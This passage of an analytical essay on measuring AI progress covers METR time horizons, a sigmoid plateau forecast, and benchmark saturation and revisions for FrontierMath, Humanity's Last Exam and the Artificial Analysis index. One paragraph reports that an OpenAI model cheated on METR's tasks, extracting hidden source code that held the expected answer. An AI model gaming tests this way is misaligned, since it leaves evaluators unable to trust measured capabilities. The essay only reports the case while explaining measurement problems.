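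The doubling time since 2019 remained at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 0.6 of a doubling in the new suite, while its predecessors kept their old values. This made the step up to GPT-4 smaller and the growth after it larger, so part of the bend in the combined series may come from joining old and new estimates. METR reports that the combined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the original did.

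### At the edge of the suite

Opus 4.6 soon came close to the limit of what version 1.1 could measure. METR's first estimate of the model's 50% horizon, in February 2026, had a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR removed a penalty that had kept its fitted curves too shallow, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR employee Cotra (2026), gives the revised estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The revised interval still spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023.

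The interval is wide because there are few long tasks and a model's success rate changes slowly with its horizon. With a β of 0.6, doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the chance of success on a 16-hour task from 46% to 56%. If all 31 long tasks took 16 hours, that would mean 17 successes instead of 14, with a sampling error of almost 3. The upper end is especially uncertain because no task lasts more than 30 hours.

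*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, argues that the 82 shortest tasks tell us almost nothing about a model as strong as Opus 4.6, which had a 94% success rate even on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. That would be right if the slope of its curve were known. But METR estimates the slope from the same results, so a few slips on the easiest tasks can move the horizon by hours. METR's own alternatives show how much depends on such choices:

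| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, corrected | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

All of these lie inside the interval, though the last one barely does. The shared slope deserves the most weight among the alternative curves because it predicted held-out tasks best.

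The figure for private tasks suggests another changeover, from HCAST to RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks removes all five RE-Bench problems, and on four of them the success rate rose from between 0 and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86 and 100% for Opus 4.6. Without the public tasks, the increase in time horizon between the two models shrinks from about 2.4-fold to roughly 1.5-fold, so a handful of tasks accounts for much of the apparent leap. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the problems, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them. Opus 4.6 may just be very good at optimisation, which most of these problems require.

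In reply to the April critique, a METR researcher agreed that the suite couldn't accurately measure the horizon of Opus 4.6. The researcher added that differences between models are generally more certain than their separate intervals suggest, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for all the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

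### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The summary gives the earlier pace as a doubling every four months, which matches the trend since 2023 in version 1.1, not the seven months in the original 2025 paper.

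Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that the models had designed and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's caution that the acceleration of 2024 may be limited to areas where a computer can check the answer.

Adding open-ended tasks extends the scale but creates another changeover between kinds of task. Suppose all tasks under 8 hours are easy to check, all longer ones require judgement, and a judgement task is as hard for AI as a checkable task four times as long. A model with a 10-hour horizon on checkable tasks would pass most tasks just under 8 hours and fail most of those just over. The measured horizon would stay at 8 hours until the horizon on checkable tasks reached 32 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, steady progress would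 look like a plateau lasting almost nine months. METR's smooth curve would blur the plateau without removing its cause. If the added tasks were instead easier than their length implies, the changeover would produce a burst of apparent progress.

Nguyen and Fithian propose two charts that would reveal such a problem. One plots each task's estimated difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans, which makes flat or steep stretches visible. The other shows how the chance of success at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, has risen from one model to the next. If the curves for two task lengths run close together, moving from one length to the other represents little progress. The November update has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics and another on the modelling method for a measure that METR calls MCI.

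Where human time predicts difficulty poorly, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting estimated ability itself. That would give up the unit of hours, which made the time horizon popular. But human timings are getting harder to collect. Another reply to the April critique points out that the incomplete set of human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench alone took several researcher-years, and that most tasks of 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained. It argues that the original form of the measure will at some point no longer be worth maintaining.

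## A plateau forecast from a sigmoid fitted to time horizons

The S-curves so far have described how a test's score depends on ability. Ability itself might also follow an S-curve over time, rising steeply for some years and then levelling off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit such a curve and that its steepest part was already over.

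### One sigmoid and a two-part model

They used the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art on its original suite, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). METR had drawn a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, which amounts to exponential growth, with an R² of 0.98. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the horizons themselves:

h = K·σ(r(t − t₀))

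Here h is the time horizon, t the release date, K the upper limit and r the early growth rate. The inflection point t₀ is the date when the horizon grows fastest, in minutes per month. The best fit put t₀ at 6 June 2025.

They give no figure for K, the curve's upper limit, but it can be bounded from their other numbers. The mean squared error over the 15 models is 27.4, so the curve can't miss any one model by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and came out two months after the inflection point, so the curve was below 158 minutes at the inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its limit at that point, so K is below 317 minutes, or about 5¼ hours.

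Their second model splits ability into a base component B and a reasoning component R, which counts only for reasoning models:

h = g₁·B(t)·(1 + g₂·R(t))

The idea is that base models' improvement slowed when scaling them up became too expensive, and reasoning training then sustained overall growth. Ge and colleagues tried three shapes for B and R: sigmoids, exponentials and splines. (They call these link functions, though here they map dates to ability rather than ability to scores.) With sigmoids, the base component has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

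### Errors measured in minutes

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | Pass or fail on each task | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | Pass or fail on each task | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | Pass or fail on each task | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

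Ge and colleagues conclude that, within their two-part model, sigmoid growth looks more plausible than exponential growth. The table only weakly supports this conclusion. If g₂ is close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials turns into METR's plain exponential, which has an error of only 340. The two-part exponential model's error of 2,875 must therefore come largely from the fitting method, not the shape of the curve. The single sigmoid has an advantage because it is the only curve fitted to minutes, the unit the table uses for errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data it was fitted to.

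Measuring errors in minutes also gives the early models almost no influence on the fit. A curve that predicted a horizon of zero for the first GPT-4, whose actual horizon was 5.4 minutes, would add 29 to the sum of squared errors. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 15% would add 428, more than the single sigmoid's total for all 15 models. The position of the inflection point therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

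The sigmoid can fit the time horizons well and still contradict their longer trend. On a logistic curve with initial growth rate r and ceiling K, the horizon h grows at a proportional rate of r(1 − h/K), which falls from the start and reaches half its initial value at the inflection point. But METR and Epoch AI both found that the horizon's proportional growth was speeding up.

The inflection point also depends on whether the time horizon h is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve has an inflection point, but its logarithm has none because it bends downwards everywhere. Whether growth has passed its inflection point is therefore partly a matter of which scale is chosen. A real upper limit would appear on either scale, since if h stops rising, so does ln h.

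### The models that came afterwards

| Model | METR published its horizon | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | – | 12 hours |

METR published its figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the data Ge and colleagues used stop in November. At 4.8 hours, Opus 4.5 was already close to the highest limit the single sigmoid allows. Opus 4.6 followed eleven days after the preprint. Version 1.1 lengthened GPT-5's horizon by about half, so for a fair comparison the limit should rise to roughly 8 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is still well above that. This one result counts against the single sigmoid but doesn't refute it, because the estimate is very uncertain and several of METR's alternative analyses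 put it close to or below the limit.

The two-part model is harder to test. If GPT-5's horizon on the original suite had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 6 hours in early June 2026. The reasoning component was then at half its limit, so its remaining growth could at most double the horizon. The base component was past its halfway point, so it could at most double the horizon again. The limit is therefore below 25 hours, and near 12 if base models had almost stopped improving. On the scale of version 1.1, these limits are roughly 38 and 19 hours. But METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it could not have used its suite to tell whether horizons levelled off there.

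Cheating made measurement even harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

Other measures had more room to register further gains. On Epoch's index, the highest score rose by about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. This is slightly faster than the pace Epoch AI had estimated for the period after April 2024. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly". The plateau that the two-part model predicted for the second half of 2026 had not appeared by November.

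*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, ranks the Wharton team's analysis first among mistaken predictions that a trend was about to flatten. Its other examples are repeated forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off and United Nations projections that the fall in birth rates would slow. The essay picked these cases because they failed, so they can't show how often such predictions go wrong. It is also a little harsh on the Wharton paper, which calls continued exponential growth plausible and disclaims any rigorous forecast. The paper was right, when it appeared, that METR's data could not rule out a plateau, but its stronger claim that the inflection point had already passed now looks wrong.

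The later conference version, *Position*, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract repeats the claim about the inflection point and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

Extrapolating the exponential was also inaccurate, but in the other direction. In January 2026, Cotra used METR's trend to estimate that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought those forecasts were much too conservative.

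### Why the data could not fix a limit

Far below its limit, a logistic curve is almost an exponential:

K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt)

The data then determine r and the product K·e^(−r·t₀), but not K and t₀ separately, because doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves the product unchanged. The logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by the fraction h/K, so at a tenth of the limit it is 10% lower.

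Suppose two curves both start out doubling every six months, but one levels off at 40 hours and the other at 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work.

| Year | Limit of 40 hours | Limit of 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| −1 | 29.6 minutes | 30.0 minutes |
| 0 | 1.9 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 1 | 6.7 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 2 | 18 hours | 32 hours |
| 3 | 30 hours | 124 hours |

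In year 0, the curves differ by 5%, although one limit is a hundred times the other. A year later, the gap is still smaller than the change in METR's estimate for GPT-5 when METR revised its task suite. An analyst who fitted K by computer in year 0 would still get a definite value, but it would mostly reflect noise in the last few points.

METR does not use a logistic fit because small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Past fits support this warning. METR's 2025 paper, which covered models up to March of that year, discussed a sigmoid whose inflection point lay far in the future. A later sigmoid, fitted to time horizons in minutes with eight more months of data, put the inflection point in the past.

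A forecaster who can't get the limit from the curve has to get it from somewhere else. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends modelling the process behind the trend, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how many people an infection can still reach. Where that is impossible, it falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version the essay uses, a trend that has lasted t years ends within the next s years with probability

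s/(t + s)

Counting from 2019, the trend in AI was seven years old, which gives a 22% chance that it would end within two years. By the same formula, the chance is 50% for the faster trend since early 2024, which was only about two years old.

### A test's plateau and an ability's plateau

A trend line can flatten because models have stopped improving or because the test has run out of hard tasks. If horizons kept doubling, models would eventually pass almost every task in METR's suite, and their scores would level off near 100%. A sigmoid fitted to these scores would locate the suite's ceiling but provide no evidence about the limits of AI.

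One can tell the two apart by giving the same successive models a harder test. If the newer models do better on it than the older ones, only the old test has plateaued. A plateau in ability should show up on every suitable test of that ability, including tests on which models still score in the middle of the range.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for research work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the Epoch index. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is good evidence against reading benchmark horizons as the length of real jobs that AI can do. It doesn't show a plateau, since the internal horizon was still growing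 and four months is a short period for judging a trend.

A scale can also hide progress at its lower end. METR's staff have yet to find an AI-designed evaluation useful, but according to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The early part of an S-curve gives little indication of when the steep part will begin or where it will end. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

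### Growth from successive S-curves

Overall AI progress can continue even if every technology behind it levels off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

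Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about such sequences. They multiply k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Each factor grows at a rate of 1 well before its inflection point and at a rate of 0 well after it. With three factors, the product therefore grows roughly as e^(3x) at first, then as e^(2x), then as e^x, and finally levels off. The plateau follows from the assumption of a fixed, finite list of technologies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that whether growth continues depends on further breakthroughs as large as reasoning, which their model can't predict.

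Growth can stay exponential if new technologies keep arriving. If each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by eight, which is three doublings, and a new one arrives every 12 months, the horizon doubles every four months on average. If they arrive every 24 months instead, it doubles every eight months. If they arrive every 12 months but each multiplies the horizon by only four, it doubles every six months. On a logarithmic chart, the technologies appear as S-shaped steps of equal height, which merge into a nearly straight line if they overlap enough, just as evenly spaced tests produced a straight average in the constructed example.

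Equal steps on a logarithmic chart mean larger and larger gains in hours. Starting from one hour, three successive eightfold improvements add 7, 56 and 448 hours. If each technology added a fixed number of hours instead, growth would be linear. Ge and colleagues assume that base and reasoning abilities multiply each other. This is reasonable because reasoning training works better on a stronger base model, but they note that nobody has properly tested the assumption.

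A forecast of a slowdown is more informative when it identifies the technology whose gains are running out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Raising that share from 1% to 50% multiplies the computing power for reinforcement learning by 50, but a developer can do that only once. After that, computing power for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total budget. This implies a return to slower exponential growth, not a plateau, and data on developers' spending could confirm or refute the premise.

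Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that four sources of progress were all still working by October 2026: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of use, and better software for agents. With several sources, overall progress depends less on any one of them. But they could still slow down together if they all rely on the same growth in spending.

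### Reading a slowdown from the end of the curve

A benchmark's S-curve might reveal a slowdown before a plateau. Suppose its task lengths are log-normally distributed and the time horizon grows exponentially. The score over time then follows a cumulative normal curve, which is symmetric, so rising from 50% to 84% takes as long as rising from 16% to 50%. If progress slows after the score reaches 50%, the second rise takes longer than the first.

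One forum user tried this by fitting logistic and normal curves with adjustable ceilings to the scores on four leaderboards. All the fitted ceilings were below 80%. The user thought it implausible that the tests had error rates above 20%, and so took the low ceilings as a sign that progress was slowing. But the first version of FrontierMath did have an error rate that high. The fitted ceiling also has the same weakness as K, because scores that are still rising provide little evidence of where they will stop.

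Comparing the two climbs avoids having to estimate a ceiling, but the test itself can make the second climb take longer even when progress is steady. If the true ceiling is 90%, the second climb takes 28% longer than the first. On a Gompertz-shaped test with no errors, it takes 42% longer, which an analyst who assumed symmetry would read as a slowdown of about 30%. Combining many benchmarks, as the forum user suggested, reduces the noise but not these biases, since most tests have some wrong answers in their answer keys and many require several correct steps.

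As with gaps between tests, comparing leading developers with later ones helps show whether the test caused a stretch of the trend. If it did, both groups go through that stretch at the same scores but on different dates.

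## Replacing exhausted tests: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis index

When a test nears saturation, its maintainers can correct its errors, build a harder version or, if it is part of an index, swap it for another test. Each option alters the curve relating ability to scores, so a trend line drawn across the change can jump or bend even if the models stay the same.

### A revision halfway up FrontierMath Tier 4

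Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to FrontierMath in July 2025. The best score at the time was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

In the meantime, on 12 June 2026, Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the test's 50 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the remaining 43, 41 are private and count towards the usual score. If models got no credit on the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the first version was about 62%.

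The table shows the best scores over time. The scores for the three GPT-5 models come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Version | Score | Logit | Logit corrected for a 62% ceiling in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (July 2025) | 1 | about 5% | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% | −1.9 | −1.4 |
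| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 38% | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 2 | 88% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The largest jump, from 38% to 88%, is between a score from before the revision and one from after it. The jump is 2.5 logits in the raw scores but 1.5 after correcting for the ceiling. The correction raises GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% to about 60%, so the revision probably accounts for a little under half of the 50-percentage-point jump.

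On the easier Tiers 1–3, the correction of faulty problems may account for the entire apparent gain. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the first version, or about 88% once corrected for the faulty problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the second version. These two scores don't show the significant increase in mathematical ability that Bogaart and colleagues see in the new results. The 88% is a rough estimate, because GPT-5.4 Pro may have matched the listed answers to some faulty problems. Running it on the corrected problems would settle the question. Epoch AI rescored some older models, though initially only "a selection of notable models", according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

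Before the audit, nobody could have made this correction accurately. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors. In October 2025, its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious and concluded that another 20% of problems were probably too hard for the models of the time. The audit found errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers, so many of the problems that looked too hard may have contained errors.

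Changes in how Epoch AI ran the test also steepened the line. In November 2025, the company gave models ten times as many tokens but reran only some recent, high-performing models, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Older models that had run out of tokens therefore kept scores that were too low.

Leaked problems are a less likely explanation for the climb. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the first version's 48 private problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those, compared with 55% of the 20 that OpenAI can't access.

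The final score is also imprecise because the test has only 41 problems. A score of 97.6% means one miss, and a second miss would lower the logit by 0.7. Even at Claude Fable 5's lower score, one problem changes the logit by 0.25, which is the difference between Epoch AI's figure of 88% and henry's 90.2%.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its refined version

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. In early 2025 the best score on the full set was 8%, according to the paper that introduced it. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of 3.5 logits. Part of that rise comes from letting the model use tools, which the earlier test didn't allow.

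Estimates of the share of faulty questions differ. In 2025 the research lab FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the listed answers in chemistry and biology. The test's makers had experts recheck questions, and the experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers overall. If models could never get credit on faulty questions, a 15% error rate would cap scores at about 85%, and a 29% rate across the whole test would cap them at 71%. Claude Fable 5.2 has already scored above 71%, so the 29% rate is too high for the test as a whole, unless models sometimes reproduce the wrong answers, which is easier when they can search the web.

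The logit of the latest score depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. A score of 74.2% has a logit of 1.1 if the ceiling is 100%, 1.9 if it is 85%, 2.5 if it is 80% and 4.5 if it is 75%. An analyst could therefore find either steady progress or a dramatic acceleration in the same score.

The guessing floor matters most for the earliest scores. About a quarter of the original questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each, so guessing could earn up to 5%. It could therefore account for more than half of the 8% score from early 2025.

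HLE-Diamond, the makers' refined version, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. All require open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so the test's floor is close to zero. Refining the questions should also have raised the ceiling, and choosing 1,000 of them will have changed the average difficulty. In an invented example that combines these changes, the old test has a floor of 5% and a ceiling of 85%, while the new one has a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 97% and a difficulty half a unit higher. Both have a slope of 1.

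| Ability relative to the old test's difficulty | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9% | 3% |
| −1 | 27% | 18% |
| 1 | 63% | 60% |
| 3 | 81% | 90% |

The line drops by about 3 points if the best model has an ability of 1 when the new tests replace the old ones, but rises by more than 8 if its ability is 3. The gap between the weakest and strongest models grows from 72 to 87 points. No single shift or stretch of the old scores reproduces the new ones, so a fair conversion requires testing weak, middling and strong models on both versions under the same conditions.

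The half-and-half mix of questions also affects the gap between models. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Both get 78% of the reasoning questions right, so all of the gap comes from the knowledge questions, on which they score 58% and 50%. If knowledge questions made up a quarter of the test, the gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.

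### An average that changes with its tests

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several tests. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, in which Astra led by 4 points, although neither model had changed. The new version dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, added two tests of professional work, and gave more weight to private tests. Artificial Analysis had delayed these changes to keep the index stable while developers released major models.

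Version 5 followed on 27 October and made larger changes:

| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
| Added | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science |
| Removed | GDPval-AA v2.1, SciCode, AA-LCR v1.1 |
| Replaced by a new version | Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| Kept | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

GPT-6 Astra now scored 57, down from 61 in early September. The highest score on the index was 58, down from 66 on 3 September, so a line through the published scores would show the frontier falling 8 points in under two months. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5, and the same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20.

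The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 between versions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, though the developer of the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, hadn't yet released its weights. Most of the new gap comes from tests that version 5 added or replaced. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on HLE-Diamond and 16 on CritPt. These tests make up 15%, 10% and 10% of the index, so the leads account for more than 8 of the 12 points. Kimi may be much weaker on harder tasks, and the older tests may not have shown this. But the wider gap in the new version is not evidence that open-weight models fell behind that month.

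Removing easy questions is enough to widen such gaps. The index now uses 40 of CritPt's original 70 physics problems, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40, and Kimi scores 45%. If both models solved all 30 of the removed problems, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, so the removal would widen the gap from 15 points to 27, but only from 0.9 to 1.1 in logits.

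Several of the current tests also give no partial credit. GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long documents, counts a task only if the answer meets every one of its roughly 13 criteria. The best score is 33%, which would correspond to meeting about 92% of the criteria if a model met each one independently. Like exact matching, this kind of scoring turns small differences between models into large differences in their scores.

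When Artificial Analysis announced version 5 of its index, it didn't say whether it had recalculated the scores of older models. To do so, it would have to run those models on every new test, which becomes impossible once developers withdraw the models. The company launched a separate Progress Index for trends over time, which puts models on one continuous scale.

A fitted latent scale can in principle adjust for a change of tests that would distort an average score. In this invented example, a hard test (difficulty 4) replaces an easy one (difficulty 0), while a third test (difficulty 1) stays. All three have a slope of 1.

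| Model | Ability | Average before the swap | Average after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 91.7% | 57.5% |
| B | 4 | 96.7% | 72.6% |

Both averages fall sharply, and the gap between the models triples from 5 to 15 points. A fit that estimates the new test's difficulty correctly still gives abilities of 3 and 4. Difficulty is hard to estimate, as the earlier sections showed, but an average doesn't include any estimate of it.

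The two kinds of index can also rank models differently. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The Artificial Analysis index ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first. The difference may come more from the choice of tests than from the method, since Astra's lead on Epoch's index is due in large part to its mathematics scores.

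On a personal blog, datamager joined four eras of the Artificial Analysis index by anchoring the scale to models instead of tests. OpenAI's o1 is fixed at 1,200 points, and no model's score changes once assigned. This keeps past scores stable but also preserves any error made at an early changeover between eras. Epoch AI's refitting can correct such errors later, but this changes scores that people have already quoted.

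### Replacing a test too early or too late

A test with a slope of 1 and no floor or ceiling to correct for gives reasonably precise results for scores between about 10% and 90%, a range of 4.4 logits. On Tier 4, the best corrected score rose by 6.1 logits in 14 months. At that pace, the best models would cross that range in about ten months.

When a replacement test is introduced too early, models score at or near zero, as they did on *FrontierMath Erdős*. Its 68 problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still unsolved in August 2026. Models must answer them with proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. The zeros are weak evidence about those four models' abilities, because a model with a true success rate of 4%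 would solve none of the 68 problems about one time in sixteen.

The low start is partly deliberate, because choosing only unsolved problems excludes any that AI had already solved. Thomas Bloom, who chose the problems, estimated that AI had solved between three and five others of this calibre. Including them would have raised Astra's score to at most 10%. Scores also depend on the budget. In further attempts, most with budgets above the standard $300 per problem, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000.

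Waiting until the old test is exhausted can leave a range of ability that neither it nor its replacement measures well. GPT-6 Astra's logit is 3.7 on Tier 4 and −3.5 on the Erdős problems, so if both tests had a slope of 1, their difficulties would be 7.2 units apart. That would leave a gap of 2.8 units between their useful ranges, equal to about six months of progress at Tier 4's pace. Even the distance of 7.2 is uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.2 from the small number of problems alone. It would be very hard to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down within the gap.

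The two tests also measure somewhat different skills. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in a form the proof checker accepts. The proof of one Erdős problem that AI had already solved took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in checkable form. A slow start on the new test could therefore reflect the difficulty of writing formal proofs rather than the difficulty of the mathematics.

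Some successors also have an unknown ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in another collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, have no solution of the required kind, so a score of 50% would have a corrected logit of anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6.

A test of intermediate difficulty would fill the gap between Tier 4 and the Erdős problems if the same models took all three. But one test rarely suits every model. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best scores on the seven tests reported as percentages ran from 33% to 78%, so the leading models still have room to improve. On one of those tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, most open-weight models scored below 10%. Their trend line would start near the floor while the leaders' line was already in the steep part of the S-curve.

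### Estimating ability from solved questions

The way models solve the questions on a saturated test may still provide information. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations tested whether this information could predict success on harder questions.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest models of the earlier group all answered it correctly. The values to predict were the newer models' abilities on the remaining questions, estimated with item response theory. The prediction methods were given only transcripts, the records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, from saturated questions that the model had answered correctly, so they could not use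 differences in correctness to predict ability.

The best method showed a language model two correct transcripts and asked which came from the more capable system. It then converted the answers into differences in ability, using comparisons between older models of known ability. Across 16 newer models and four subjects, its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the previous group. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

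An error of 0.26 means a typical prediction missed by about half a unit. The eight models from early 2026 spanned only about half a unit in science, so the method is better at placing a new generation above the last one than at ranking the models within it.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes no progress at all. In coding, the average ability in the published estimates rose from about −0.9 in early 2025 to 0.3 in late 2025 and 1.3 in early 2026. A forecaster who expected the first rise to repeat would have predicted 1.5 for every model in the last group, with a mean squared error of about 0.14. The transcript method had the same error in coding, averaged over the two later periods. The comparison is rough because the published averages include the saturated questions. Transcripts would be more useful if they could detect a change of pace, which extrapolation can't do because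 it assumes a constant pace.

The method's errors didn't grow as new models moved further beyond the old ones, and in coding it beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, even though their reasoning was hidden. But in mathematics it failed badly in early 2025, when the new group included reasoning models for the first time. Its predictions for those five models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, and removing the reasoning from the transcripts only halved the squared error. Anyone using the method to bridge a gap between tests then would have missed much of the improvement.

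## Anthropic's internal index and the twofold acceleration reported in 2026

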